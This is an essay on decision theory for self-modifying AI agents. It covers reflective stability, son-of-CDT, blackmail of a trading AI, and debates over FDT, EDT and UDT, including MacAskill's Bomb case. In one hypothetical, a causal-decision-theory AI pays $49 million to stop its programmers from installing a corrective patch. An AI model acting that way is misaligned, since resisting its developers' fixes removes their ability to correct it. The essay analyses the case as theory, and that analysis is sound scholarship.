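Consistent preferences don't determine which decision theory an agent follows, but an agent that can rewrite its own code might choose one for itself. If it expects its present theory to serve it badly, it can switch to a better one and repeat the process until it reaches a theory it doesn't want to change, which is called a fixed point. Working out what particular agents would do makes it doubtful that there is only one fixed point, or that agents reach it whichever theory they start with. People who speak of "the theory that capable agents would adopt" seem to assume both.

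### Theories that recommend themselves

The philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out in 1982 that choosing a decision method is itself a decision problem, so we can use a decision theory to choose among decision theories. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), Christopher Meacham turned this idea into a precise test of whether a theory recommends itself. A strategy, in this test, is a complete list of what to do in every possible decision problem. The test uses the theory to rank all strategies according to an agent's beliefs and utilities at a given moment. The theory recommends itself if the strategy its followers carry out ranks first or ties for first. AI researchers usually call this property reflective stability. The followers of a reflectively stable theory would not choose to replace it.

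Meacham sets aside agents who expect their memory, values or willpower to fail. For example, someone who knows that a coin landed heads, and that they will forget this, has a reason to adopt the rule "always bet on heads", but only because of their faulty memory, not because of a flaw in their decision theory.

EDT and CDT both fail the test even without such cases. EDT fails in the version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. An agent following EDT takes both boxes whatever it sees, because once it sees the contents, its choice is no longer evidence about them. The predictor foresees this and leaves one box empty, so the agent gets $1,000. But before the agent sees the boxes, EDT ranks the strategy of taking only that box, regardless of what it sees, much higher, because agents with that strategy usually find $1,000,000 in it.

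For CDT, Meacham uses a puzzle with no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in Eden, which is worth 10 to her. One more piece can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite number, so she is better off accepting each piece, whatever she does about the others. She accepts them all and ends up at −9. If she had followed a rule of taking only the first hundred pieces, she would have had nearly the whole apple and stayed in Eden.

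In more ordinary choices, an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to switch theories. In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) considers an agent that will face a single choice between two options but doesn't know which choice it will be. He proves that maximising expected utility recommends itself whatever choices the agent expects, provided that the option it picks has no bearing on which state the world is in. An agent following the theory always picks the option with the highest expected utility by its own estimate, so it can't expect to do better on average with another theory. The proviso fails in Newcomb-like problems, and Pettigrew leaves open whether CDT and EDT still recommend themselves there. He also warns that a theory's recommending itself proves little, since a theory that permits every option does so too.

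### Before and after the copying

Soares and Fallenstein apply the same test to an AI that follows CDT. At time 1, the AI has a chance to edit its own code. At time 2, somebody copies it. At time 3, the original and the copy each get another chance to edit themselves. At time 4, they play a prisoner's dilemma against each other, in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

At time 1, the agent can foresee that if it keeps CDT, the copy will follow CDT too, both will defect, and the agent will get 1. If the agent turns itself into a program that cooperates, the copy will cooperate too, and the agent will get 2. Because the edit would cause the copy to cooperate, CDT recommends giving up CDT.

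Suppose the agent misses this chance. By time 3 the copy is running separately, and the agent can no longer affect it by changing its own code. CDT now recommends defecting, as it does against any existing copy, even though the agent's preferences are the same as at time 1. Both agents therefore leave their code unchanged, defect, and get 1 each.

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an agent's preferences alone don't determine what it is aiming at. They use the term "optimization target" for the combination of an agent's preferences and its method for supposing that it takes a given act.

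A CDT agent's optimization target can change over time even if its preferences don't. CDT holds fixed whatever the present choice can't influence, and this includes more and more as time passes. At time 1 the agent's choice can still affect the copy's behaviour, but by time 3 the agent treats that behaviour as fixed. The agent can foresee that its later self will choose by a standard it doesn't now share, so it is willing to give something up to bind that later self.

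### Son-of-CDT

A CDT agent with this problem wants all its later choices to serve the target it has now. So if it can rewrite itself at time t, it adopts the rule of always doing what would have been best according to the causal suppositions it makes at time t. AI researchers call the result son-of-CDT, and it is not an FDT agent.

Suppose a CDT agent starts running on Monday, can rewrite itself on Wednesday, and will face Newcomb's problem on Friday. If the predictor will scan its code on Thursday, the agent makes itself a one-boxer on Wednesday, because this will cause her to fill the opaque box. If she instead scanned the code on Monday and worked out from it what the agent would turn itself into, her prediction is already made by Wednesday, and becoming a two-boxer is worth an extra $1,000 whatever she predicted. The best program for the agent to write on Wednesday is therefore one that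 takes one box after a Thursday scan and both boxes after a Monday scan.

Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the moment of rewriting as having "magical significance" for the new agent. Any agents it builds will treat the same moment as special, so further rewriting won't change this. Son-of-CDT is therefore a fixed point of self-modification, but a different one from FDT.

Rob Bensinger, who has worked at MIRI, argues that the rule is arbitrary and calls son-of-CDT a "strange frankenstein theory". He imagines a woman who adopts son-of-CDT at 20 and later has to decide whether to vote along with people who think as she does. He says she will cooperate with friends if they came to think alike during the summer after her 20th birthday, but not if they did so the summer before. She will also ignore any similarity that comes from growing up together or belonging to the same species.

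Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher sympathetic to CDT, replies that the agent would ignore the later similarities too. A CDT agent gives its successor a disposition only if doing so causes something good, and this agent wouldn't cause her friends to vote by making herself responsive to her correlations with them.

Garfinkel seems to be right about friends who think alike because they read the same book. A voter who adopts a new disposition has no effect on them, whenever they read it. But if they voted because they could tell that she was the sort of person who would, then adopting the disposition influenced their votes, and she has a reason to adopt it. Her reason depends on whether rewriting her disposition causally affects their choices, and timing matters only because effects come after their causes. This makes son-of-CDT less of a patchwork than Bensinger suggests, since CDT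 has always considered only what the agent can influence. It is still awkward that what the agent can influence depends on when it happened to get the chance to rewrite itself.

### Two kinds of blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein use two blackmail cases to show a drawback of this. In one, a wealthy AI trades on the stock market. A researcher, known for his honesty, can predict the AI perfectly from its source code, and he has written a virus that would crash the market, costing him and the AI at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and the AI can stop it only by paying him $100 million. He is very risk-averse, so he will release it only if he is confident that the AI will pay.

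In counterfactual blackmail, the researcher obtains the code of an AI that follows CDT. Once the virus is out, paying costs the AI $100 million and refusing costs at least $150 million, so the AI would pay. The researcher foresees this, releases the virus and collects the money. He would not have released the virus if the AI had been certain to refuse.

A CDT agent can repair this weakness if it acts early enough. Before the researcher takes the code, the agent can commit to refuse, which would cause him to leave it alone. This would save $100 million, so the agent should be willing to pay almost that much to make the commitment.

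In retro blackmail, the researcher has the agent's original source code, from before it made any changes to itself. The agent knows this, and it has a chance to commit itself to refusing before he decides whether to release the virus. The researcher knows about this chance too, so he uses the original code to predict what the agent will do with it. These are the agent's losses:

| | He predicts that it will refuse | He predicts that it will pay |
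|---|---|---|
| Agent commits to refusing | $0 | $150 million |
| Agent makes no commitment | $0 | $100 million |

The prediction depends on the original code, and nothing the agent does now can change what that code was. A CDT agent therefore treats the column as fixed. In the left column a commitment makes no difference, and in the right column it costs an extra $50 million. So the agent makes no commitment, the researcher predicts this, and the agent loses $100 million.

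Acting earlier doesn't help this time. Even before the researcher stole the code, a CDT agent would have declined to commit itself, because its original code was already in the past when it started running. A CDT agent never wants to remove this weakness, so its successors inherit it. Meacham gives a simpler case of the same kind, in which a predictor fills the boxes before the agent is born. A CDT agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000, even if it can bind itself to any plan.

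The agent may even pay to stay vulnerable. Suppose its programmers are about to install a patch that would make it refuse, and it is certain the researcher predicted that it would not have the patch. It expects to lose $150 million with the patch and $100 million without it. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it would pay $49 million to prevent the repair, which by its own estimate leaves it $1 million better off. A less confident agent would pay less. One that gave this prediction a 50% chance would pay at most $25 million, the patch's expected cost.

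An FDT agent reasons that the researcher is predicting the output of its own decision function, so his prediction will match its decision and only the top left and bottom right cells of the table are possible. Committing then costs nothing, while not committing costs $100 million, so the agent commits and the researcher leaves it alone. Suppose instead that his predictions are right only a fraction r of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. The agent then expects to lose (1 − r) × $150 million if it commits and r × $100 million if it doesn't, so committing is better whenever r is above 60%.

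Even 60% may be hard to reach if the AI has changed a great deal since somebody took its code. But the researcher only has to predict whether an agent that started out with CDT would choose to protect itself, and he can do that using the argument above.

Yudkowsky expects the same weakness in bargaining. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division of $10, and if the other rejects it, neither gets anything. An opponent who can predict a CDT agent will commit to rejecting any offer below $9.99, and the CDT agent will offer $9.99 and keep a cent. Yudkowsky argues that the opponent can treat son-of-CDT the same way, because the CDT parent sees no way to influence the opponent's policy by building a tougher successor.

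The AI researcher Michael Cohen doubts that the opponent could identify the victims. An agent's actions have countless effects on which other agents come to exist, so it's unclear which of them count as its offspring. If the term covers everyone who came into existence after the first causal decision theorist, the opponent would have to bully nearly everybody. This is a good objection to a general policy of bullying the descendants of CDT agents, but it doesn't help much against retro blackmail, where the blackmailer already has the code of the agent he wants to exploit.

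### Are EDT, FDT and UDT more stable?

Soares and Fallenstein think EDT is unstable for much the same reasons as CDT, and they illustrate this with another blackmail case. The trading AI thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts whether the AI would pay him $100 million if he asked. He sends his demand only if there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI would refuse. He explains all this in the message.

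An EDT agent that gets the message pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. But before any message arrives, EDT recommends becoming an agent that refuses. An agent that would pay loses $100 million in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal and $150 million in the rest, for an expected loss of $100.2 million. An agent that would refuse loses $150 million in the 0.4% of cases with a scandal and nothing otherwise, for an expected loss of $600,000.

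Lukas Finnveden argues in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that an EDT agent wouldn't turn itself into an updateless one, which would keep choosing by the odds the original agent started with. In his example, Alice and Bob each build a successor, and each successor can then pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can build one that never pays or one that follows an updateless version of EDT. She believes that two updateless successors would almost certainly act alike, and that there is a 50% chance that Bob will build one. Her own choice of successor gives her no evidence about what Bob or his successor will do.

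An updateless successor to Alice would pay, since its expected gain is 50% × $10 − $1 = $4. But Alice herself has no reason to want this, because Bob's side is just as likely to send her the $10 if her successor keeps its dollar. She therefore builds a successor that never pays. Finnveden suspects that this result generalises as long as nobody can observe or predict anyone else's choice. An EDT agent would then build a successor that helps the agents whose choices correlated with the EDT agent's own choice, and ignores correlations with the successor's choices. The successor would also look for evidence about who those agents were.

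UDT does better on this test. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove stability results for it in *Understanding Trust*, though they describe these as preliminary sketches. They start with the version that picks a whole policy at once, and assume that an agent's expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, there is another that produces the same outward behaviour without any rewriting. Both policies then have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, though it may be indifferent.

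This assumption is called Policy Fairness, and some assumption like it is unavoidable. If somebody punished agents just for keeping their decision theory, every theory would recommend changing. An environment that punished programs for being written in C++ instead of Python would be unfair in the same way. Real environments may well be unfair to AI systems. For example, developers who read a model's reasoning and retrain it if they dislike what they read are responding to how it thinks as well as what it does.

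Demski and colleagues aren't very satisfied with their own proof. An agent that works out its response to every possible observation in one enormous calculation never has to trust its later self, because its later self has nothing left to decide. No real agent could do this. They therefore also study Dai's original version of UDT, which picks single actions, and add a second assumption to rule out the cases where that version misses the best policy. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" because it comes close to assuming that the agent's choices are good.

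Being updateless isn't enough by itself. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) distinguishes six theories by whether they suppose an act evidentially, causally or functionally, and whether they update on observations. Updateless CDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem but defects against a twin. Soares and Fallenstein find a similar pattern in the blackmail cases, where updateless CDT refuses to pay in counterfactual blackmail but pays in retro blackmail.

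FDT's stability depends on the version. A version that updates on what it sees is unstable in the coin-toss case, where a predictor rewards agents on tails only if they would pay on heads. It refuses to pay once the coin has landed heads, although before the toss it would have committed to paying. A version that chooses policies should avoid this. But a theorem about FDT would need an exact definition of logical counterfactuals, which nobody has yet supplied.

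### Where an agent ends up depends on where it starts

Imagine three AI systems with the same goals and beliefs, one starting with CDT, one with EDT and one with a policy-choosing form of FDT. Each has a twin that has been running elsewhere for a year, and all six can now rewrite themselves before playing a prisoner's dilemma against their twins. The CDT agent makes sure it will defect, because it cannot influence its twin. The EDT agent makes itself a cooperator, because deciding to do so is strong evidence that its twin is doing the same. The FDT agent sees no reason to change itself, and cooperates. All three are intelligent and well informed, but their present theories give them no reason to converge, however long they think.

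This undermines step 4 of the argument about AI, which moves from the ideal theory to a forecast of what capable systems will do. If agents improve themselves by the standards of the theory they already have, we can't tell which theory a system will follow just from knowing that it is extremely capable. We also need to know how it made decisions to begin with, which for present systems means looking at their training. In this respect a decision theory is more like a goal than a factual belief, which evidence can correct. A CDT agent won't learn from any observation that it ought to care about correlations it can't influence.

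A weaker claim about convergence still holds, because son-of-CDT behaves like FDT in several problems. It one-boxes if the predictor examines it after the rewriting, refuses ordinary blackmail, and cooperates with copies made of it later. The two differ when correlations don't arise from the rewriting, such as those between systems that already existed, or between separate systems that learned from the same data. The starting theory may make little practical difference if such correlations rarely affect what an AI can achieve, but it could matter a lot if many similar systems are already running.

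The attitude to risk that an agent would choose for itself can also depend on the one it starts with, even without a predictor or a twin. Pettigrew examines a theory in which agents distort probabilities before weighing outcomes. A cautious agent might square the chance of doing better than the worst outcome, so that it treats a 50% chance as 25%. In his calculations, this agent would prefer a somewhat less cautious successor, but it doesn't think a plain expected-utility maximiser would do better than itself. A risk-seeking agent, which takes the square root instead, does think the maximiser would do better. If the two agents could change, their attitudes to risk would become more alike, but wouldn't necessarily become the same.

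Other formal work on self-modification has mostly avoided Newcomb-like problems. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) assumes that what an agent observes can't depend on how it has modified itself. This is reasonable if nobody can see inside the agent, but it excludes predictors who read the agent's code and act on what they find. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) models imperfect agents that choose both an action and their next policy at every step. An agent that makes mistakes about actions can also make mistakes about policies, so a real system might end up with a decision theory that its old one would not have recommended.

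All these results assume that an agent judges new theories by the one it already has. People don't always do this. A philosopher who has defended CDT for years may give it up after thinking about retro blackmail, without first calculating whether changing her mind will cause anything good. Dai hopes that AI systems could also choose a decision theory by reasoning competently about philosophy, and an AI that did so might reject son-of-CDT because the line it draws seemed arbitrary. But he thinks we are far from understanding philosophical reasoning well enough to build such a system on purpose. Two such systems would also agree only if they had similar standards for what counts as a good argument, and those standards would have to come from somewhere too.

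## Is the theory whose followers do best the correct one?

If agents judge decision theories only by the theory they already follow, they may never agree on one. Results might provide an outside test. On the success-first view, the correct theory is the one whose followers end up with the most when everyone faces the same problems. Yudkowsky and Soares base most of their case for FDT on this view, so step 3 of the argument about AI largely depends on it too.

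### The success-first view

In 1986, the philosopher David Gauthier proposed that a disposition to choose in a certain way is rational if and only if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as they would with any other. Edward McClennen complained in 1990 that the standard account makes rationality a liability when it ought to be an asset. Meacham argued more cautiously that if we expect followers of one theory to be generally richer than followers of another, we have a prima facie reason to prefer the first.

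Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, gave the view its name and a much fuller defence. He thinks decision theorists should work like researchers testing a drug, except that they can use thought experiments, because the description of a problem already fixes the results. They should write down what the agent believes, imagine a world in which those beliefs are accurate, and work out how well different agents do there on average. Greene was inspired by the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize if a partner in another room named the same side. Under standard game theory, they should pick at random, which wins half the time. Most people say heads and win more often. Schelling concluded that the best rule anyone can find is a rational rule, whatever the justification for it.

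Greene thinks people disagree about Newcomb's problem because they would vary different things in an experiment. If we vary the act and keep the contents of the boxes fixed, taking both boxes earns an extra $1,000. If we vary the decision theory a person follows, the predictor responds to the difference, and followers of one-boxing theories mostly get $1,000,000. Both experiments measure causes and effects, so a person could favour one-boxing without accepting EDT. Greene would vary the theory, because he finds it odd to treat rationality as another thing that can keep people from their goals, like bad luck, false beliefs or poor abilities.

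This explains the disagreement well, but it doesn't settle which experiment we should care about. Someone standing in front of the boxes can choose only what to do now, because the predictor has already examined their theory.

### The argument from utility

Yudkowsky and Soares use a case that the philosopher Derek Parfit devised. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 when they arrive. The driver can't enforce a promise to pay, but can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000.

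Once in the city, an agent following CDT or EDT gains nothing by paying. She can foresee this in the desert, so she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves her there. An agent following FDT pays. If the driver misjudges 1% of each kind of agent, the FDT agent expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, and the others expect to lose $990,000.

Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes has the same structure, with the full box in place of the lift. Yet many people who would pay the driver would also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that we shouldn't trust intuitions about such cases much, and they give three arguments for taking one box. First, agents following CDT and EDT would commit themselves to one-boxing if they could do so early enough, and it should be rational to do what you would have committed yourself to do. Second, an EDT agent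 would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what is in the box, though information shouldn't make a rational agent worse off. Third, agents who take one box end up richer.

They think the other two arguments are persuasive because of this last one. They ask us to imagine hiding decision theory textbooks from our loved ones, in case they adopt the "correct" theory and do worse as a result.

Causal decision theorists usually answer that two-boxing dominates, since taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever the predictor did. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that dominance isn't a neutral standard. To say that one act dominates another, we have to hold something fixed, and each theory holds different things fixed. If we hold fixed the match between the prediction and the choice, one-boxing pays more. They are right about this, but success isn't a neutral standard either, because we have to decide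 which agents to compare.

### Evidential blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein argue against EDT with a case they call evidential blackmail. In it, an honest researcher demands $100 million from a trading AI if there is a scandal or the AI would pay, but not both.

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that would pay | Gets the demand, loses $100 million | No demand, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
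| AI that would refuse | No demand, loses nothing | Gets the demand, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

A scandal would cost both agents the same amount, but the agent whose policy is to pay has a 99.6% chance of handing over $100 million. Refusing is therefore the better policy however likely the scandal is, yet EDT recommends paying once the demand has arrived.

Defenders of EDT point out that its followers get rich in Newcomb's problem. Here its followers end up much poorer, while followers of CDT and FDT, who refuse, do well. The usual defence of EDT in the smoking lesion doesn't help, because this AI could know its own desires perfectly and still learn about the scandal from its decision.

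A defender of EDT can reply that an agent reading the demand should compare itself with others who have the same evidence. In the same table, agents that receive the demand lose $100 million if they pay and $150 million if they refuse, so EDT's followers, who pay, do better by this standard. They also do better in the original Newcomb's problem, where nobody has seen inside the opaque box.

But an agent can win every comparison of this kind and still lose overall. In an example by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, the Yankees play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win its bet. Whichever it hears, the Red Sox are the better bet, because they pay more if it wins and lose it less if it loses. So an EDT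 agent always bets on the Red Sox and should expect to lose $7 over the ten games. A CDT agent ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and should expect to gain $7.

Meacham considers one more defense of EDT. An EDT agent that could bind itself in advance would commit to betting on the Yankees and, in the blackmail case, to refusing. Perhaps, then, its losses are due to its inability to bind itself and not to its theory. Meacham rejects this defense because an agent that can bind itself has an extra option and so faces a different problem. We want to know what an agent without that option should do.

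### "Why aren't you rich?"

In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theorists have to explain why they end up with less money than one-boxers. They usually say that the predictor offered the one-boxers better options.

If a predictor is right about 99 of 100 one-boxers and 99 of 100 two-boxers, the opaque box is full for 99 one-boxers, who get $1,000,000 each, and for one two-boxer, who gets $1,001,000. It is empty for the other one-boxer, who gets nothing, and for the other 99 two-boxers, who get $1,000 each. The one-boxers are much richer on average, but among people whose opaque boxes have the same contents, two-boxers always get $1,000 more. On the two-boxers' view, the one-boxers are rich because of what the predictor gave them, and their own choice cost them $1,000.

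Meacham finds this unsatisfying, since it shows only that CDT is consistent. Greene adds that causal decision theorists shouldn't say that the predictor rewards irrationality, because she rewards people she expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. He thinks that if rationality is about choosing the act with the best effects, causal decision theorists should just accept that rational people sometimes end up worse off.

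This answer works less well in a case called Death in Damascus. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. Death has already predicted which city he will be in and will be waiting there. The man can stay for free or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and he values survival at $1,000,000. Under FDT, he should stay and save his money. Under CDT, he has no stable choice, because the more he expects to be in one city, the safer the other looks.

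Now suppose he can pay $1 to choose between the two cities by tossing a truly random coin, which Death can't predict. Half of the people who pay survive, while nearly everyone else dies. But a CDT agent won't pay, because CDT treats Death's location as fixed, and a coin toss between the two cities then can't be better than going to the better one. If he dies, he can't complain that he had worse options than the people who paid, because one of the cities was safe for him too and he went to the other.

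Greene suggests that a defender of CDT could reply that the man's deliberation ends in a tie, so he needs some way to break it, and a method that Death can't predict is worth far more than $1. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that CDT supports this reply. They argue that a CDT agent would treat his own predictable way of breaking the tie as if Death couldn't predict it, and would therefore see no advantage in the coin.

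### What counts as a fair test?

The followers of any decision theory do badly if somebody punishes them for following it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a theory that tells people to choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet. Its followers would do very well if a predictor paid them for following it and punished everybody else, but that wouldn't make it a good theory.

They therefore claim only that FDT seems to do best in fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor doesn't care how or why people one-box. They say they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

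Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that they can't define fairness precisely. Suppose someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. An FDT agent always loses this game, and an agent following CDT or EDT might win. The game seems unfair, and it would be better to compare the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent that has to act differently from a copy of itself. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't have a general method for translating problems this way.

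Greene defines a fair test as one whose conditions for reward or punishment don't essentially refer to the theory an agent follows. This excludes a predictor who pays people for being evidential decision theorists. It isn't clear that the definition excludes the game with the copy, where the rule refers only to what a particular machine does.

A decision problem is meant to count as fair to an agent if the payout "depends only on its behaviour". Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the whole dispute is about what "depends" means here. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do best in fair problems. A causal decision theorist can call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the payout also depends on the contents of a box that the agent can't control. Schwarz sees a reading on which FDT does better in many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

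Abram Demski, who worked on the stability results for UDT, offers a more exact standard for problems that can be written as a tree of chance events and choices by a single player. In these problems, he says, getting the most utility means having the policy with the highest expected value, calculated from the probabilities at the start, and UDT always picks that policy. This standard won't persuade a causal decision theorist, because it measures success by the same formula that UDT maximises.

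Some complaints about fairness are weaker. The 2026 essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* jokes that FDT lowers its followers' utility in the actual world, because academic philosophers think they are silly. A commenter replied that for any decision theory, we can imagine a world that punishes people for following it. The essay also says that EDT's followers do better in the smoking lesion, because they smoke less and so are healthier on average. But not smoking doesn't remove the lesion. If 20% of people have it, and it raises the risk of cancer from 1% to 99%, then 20.6% of EDT's followers will get cancer, the same rate as everyone else. The only difference is that EDT's followers miss the pleasure of smoking.

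### The bomb in the left-hand box

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks FDT fails even when theories are judged by how well their followers do. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, he describes a case called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and you will slowly burn to death if you take that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100.

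A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to find out which of two boxes you would take, Left or Right. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted you would take Right, and nothing there if she predicted Left. She makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

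Under CDT and EDT, you should pay the $100, but under FDT you should take Left, because if your decision function returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too, and there would almost certainly be no bomb.

MacAskill thinks this breaks one of the most basic constraints on a decision theory, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this constraint, if you are certain what state the world is in and what each option will bring you, you should choose the option with the highest payoff. Here you can see the bomb, so you know what each option will bring. He says a similar principle about near-certainty would work just as well for people who object that nobody should ever be completely certain.

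FDT's policy looks much better in advance. Let V be the value of your life in dollars, and suppose the predictor is equally reliable about both choices. If you are someone who takes Left even when you see a bomb, you will see one only if she makes a mistake, so you expect to lose V × 10⁻²⁴. If you are someone who takes Right when you see a bomb, you will almost certainly see one, and you expect to lose almost exactly $100. FDT's policy is worse only if

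V > $100 × 10²⁴ = $10²⁶

which is a hundred trillion trillion dollars. If you value your life at $10 million, the risk costs you a hundredth of a trillionth of a thousandth of a dollar. People take far greater risks to save far less than $100 whenever they cross a busy road to get to a cheaper shop.

Demski's reply to MacAskill relies on these odds. He thinks a decision problem should specify how agents get into it, and that we should judge agents by how well they deal with the whole process. MacAskill describes the case from the point of view of someone already in a situation that FDT's followers face once in a trillion trillion times. Demski compares the complaint to that of a gambler who accepts a bet at excellent odds, loses, and then calls the bet irrational.

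The comparison isn't quite right, because a gambler can't withdraw a bet after the dice have landed, but you can still take Right. If the gambler could walk away without paying, MacAskill would tell him to. So the two sides can agree about which policy is better to adopt in advance and still disagree about whether that is a reason for you to burn now.

MacAskill also questions whether the starting odds should count at all. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. He says that judging your choice by your earlier beliefs would imply that you should take the avocado. Demski answers that the best policy by your earlier beliefs is to eat whichever you turn out to like, so UDT recommends hummus. This answer works because UDT lets agents use what they learn. It departs from ordinary advice only when an agent's response to some information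 affects what happens in cases where it would have learned something else. Bomb is such a case, because the predictor's decision about the bomb depends on how you would respond to seeing one.

### What did the simulation see?

A commenter on the 2026 essay asked why an FDT agent can't simply follow the rule "take Left unless there is a bomb in it". Whether the agent can do this depends on a detail that Wei Dai noticed in MacAskill's description.

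If the simulated agent saw an empty Left box, it would take Left under this rule, and the predictor would leave the real box empty. You would then see a bomb only if she had made a mistake, and nothing you did would change her prediction, so UDT tells you to take Right, as common sense does. The case is a problem for UDT only if the simulated agent saw a bomb, because the rule would then make it take Right, and the predictor would put a bomb in the real box.

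In the second version, you can't tell whether you are the real person or the simulation. Dai imagines a selfish person who reasons that if he is the simulation, his choice doesn't matter to him, because the simulation is about to end, and that if he is real, Left will kill him. So he takes Right. UDT can't represent this sort of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, and nothing in those histories marks one of the people as "me". Dai accepts that this is a problem for using UDT with humans, who plausibly are selfish in this way. He doesn't think it matters for AI systems, since it wouldn't make sense to give them such values.

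The 2026 essay rejects the idea that you might be the simulation, arguing that you know you are conscious and we can stipulate that the simulation isn't. A good reply from a commenter is that if you can tell whether you are the simulation, and this affects what you do, the simulation is no longer a good guide to your behaviour.

Bomb may also be persuasive partly because readers doubt the predictor's accuracy, which the case stipulates. A real person who read the note would suspect that the predictor was a fraud. Suppose you started with a one-in-a-million suspicion that she puts a bomb in Left whatever people would do. Then taking Left would be the worse policy, even in advance, if you valued your life at more than about $100 million. If the suspicion were one in ten thousand, the threshold would be about $1 million. So even FDT would recommend Right unless you trusted the stated error rate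 almost completely.

### The price of guaranteed payoffs

Guaranteed Payoffs also rules out some choices that many people find sensible. When the hitchhiker reaches the city, she is certain of the facts, and keeping her $1,000 has the higher payoff, so paying would violate the principle.

A MIRI employee gave another example in reply to MacAskill. A good predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin. You win $2 if you call it correctly and owe $1 if you don't. You can refuse to pay if you lose, but the predictor pays winners only if it predicts they would have paid after losing. Someone who would pay expects to gain 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. Someone who follows Guaranteed Payoffs refuses to pay after losing, so the predictor never pays them and they gain nothing.

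A defender of the principle can accept all this and say that it shows why it is useful to be able to bind yourself. On this view, an agent that hasn't bound itself has no reason to act as if it had. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a compromise. It treats the reason for taking Left in a case like Bomb as something like cooperating with your past self, which it places outside decision theory. The post says that this makes FDT's advice much less counterintuitive and changes nothing in practice. But the compromise weakens the success-first argument, because if you take Left out of something like loyalty to your past self, you can admit that it is the worse option for you now.

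### Better off in which situations?

Schwarz makes the same objection with lower stakes. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. He is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you know you will never be in a similar situation again. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay, because you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

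He admits that he can't prove this from neutral premises, but he thinks it shows that "doing better" has two meanings. Among people who face the demand, those who follow CDT do much better. Those who follow FDT do better only if we also count how rarely they face it.

In another of his examples, FDT's followers may do worse even across a lifetime. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he probably wouldn't exist, so FDT recommends having them. A man who followed CDT would stay childless and be happier.

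This case is less damaging than it looks. The happy man exists because his father followed FDT, and he probably wouldn't have been born if his father had followed CDT too. We could also call the test unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, since the outcome depends on somebody else's behaviour. But then we would have to explain why it is fair for an agent's outcome to depend on what its twin does.

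The 2026 essay has a similar case with a longer delay. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes you from a deep sleep only if he expects you to cut off your own leg thirty years later, painfully and for no benefit. The essay's author thinks it would be crazy to cut off your leg after thirty years awake. A commenter objected that the same reasoning would justify taking both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. That is a fair objection to someone who takes one box because they think being predictable benefits them, but not to a follower of CDT, who takes both boxes anyway. It also doesn't work against a follower of EDT, because taking one box is evidence of a million dollars that you can't see, while cutting off your leg is evidence only that you are awake, which you already knew.

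Schwarz also doubts that an agent's success reveals much about its decision theory, because success also depends on the agent's preferences. Suppose two clones each get five years in prison if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Selfish clones following CDT both confess. But if each cares about the other's sentence as much as her own, staying silent is never worse for her and may be much better. Similarly, a proud CDT agent who would rather be ruined than give in will seldom attract blackmailers. Schwarz expects CDT agents with preferences like these to do well in a world like ours. They would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

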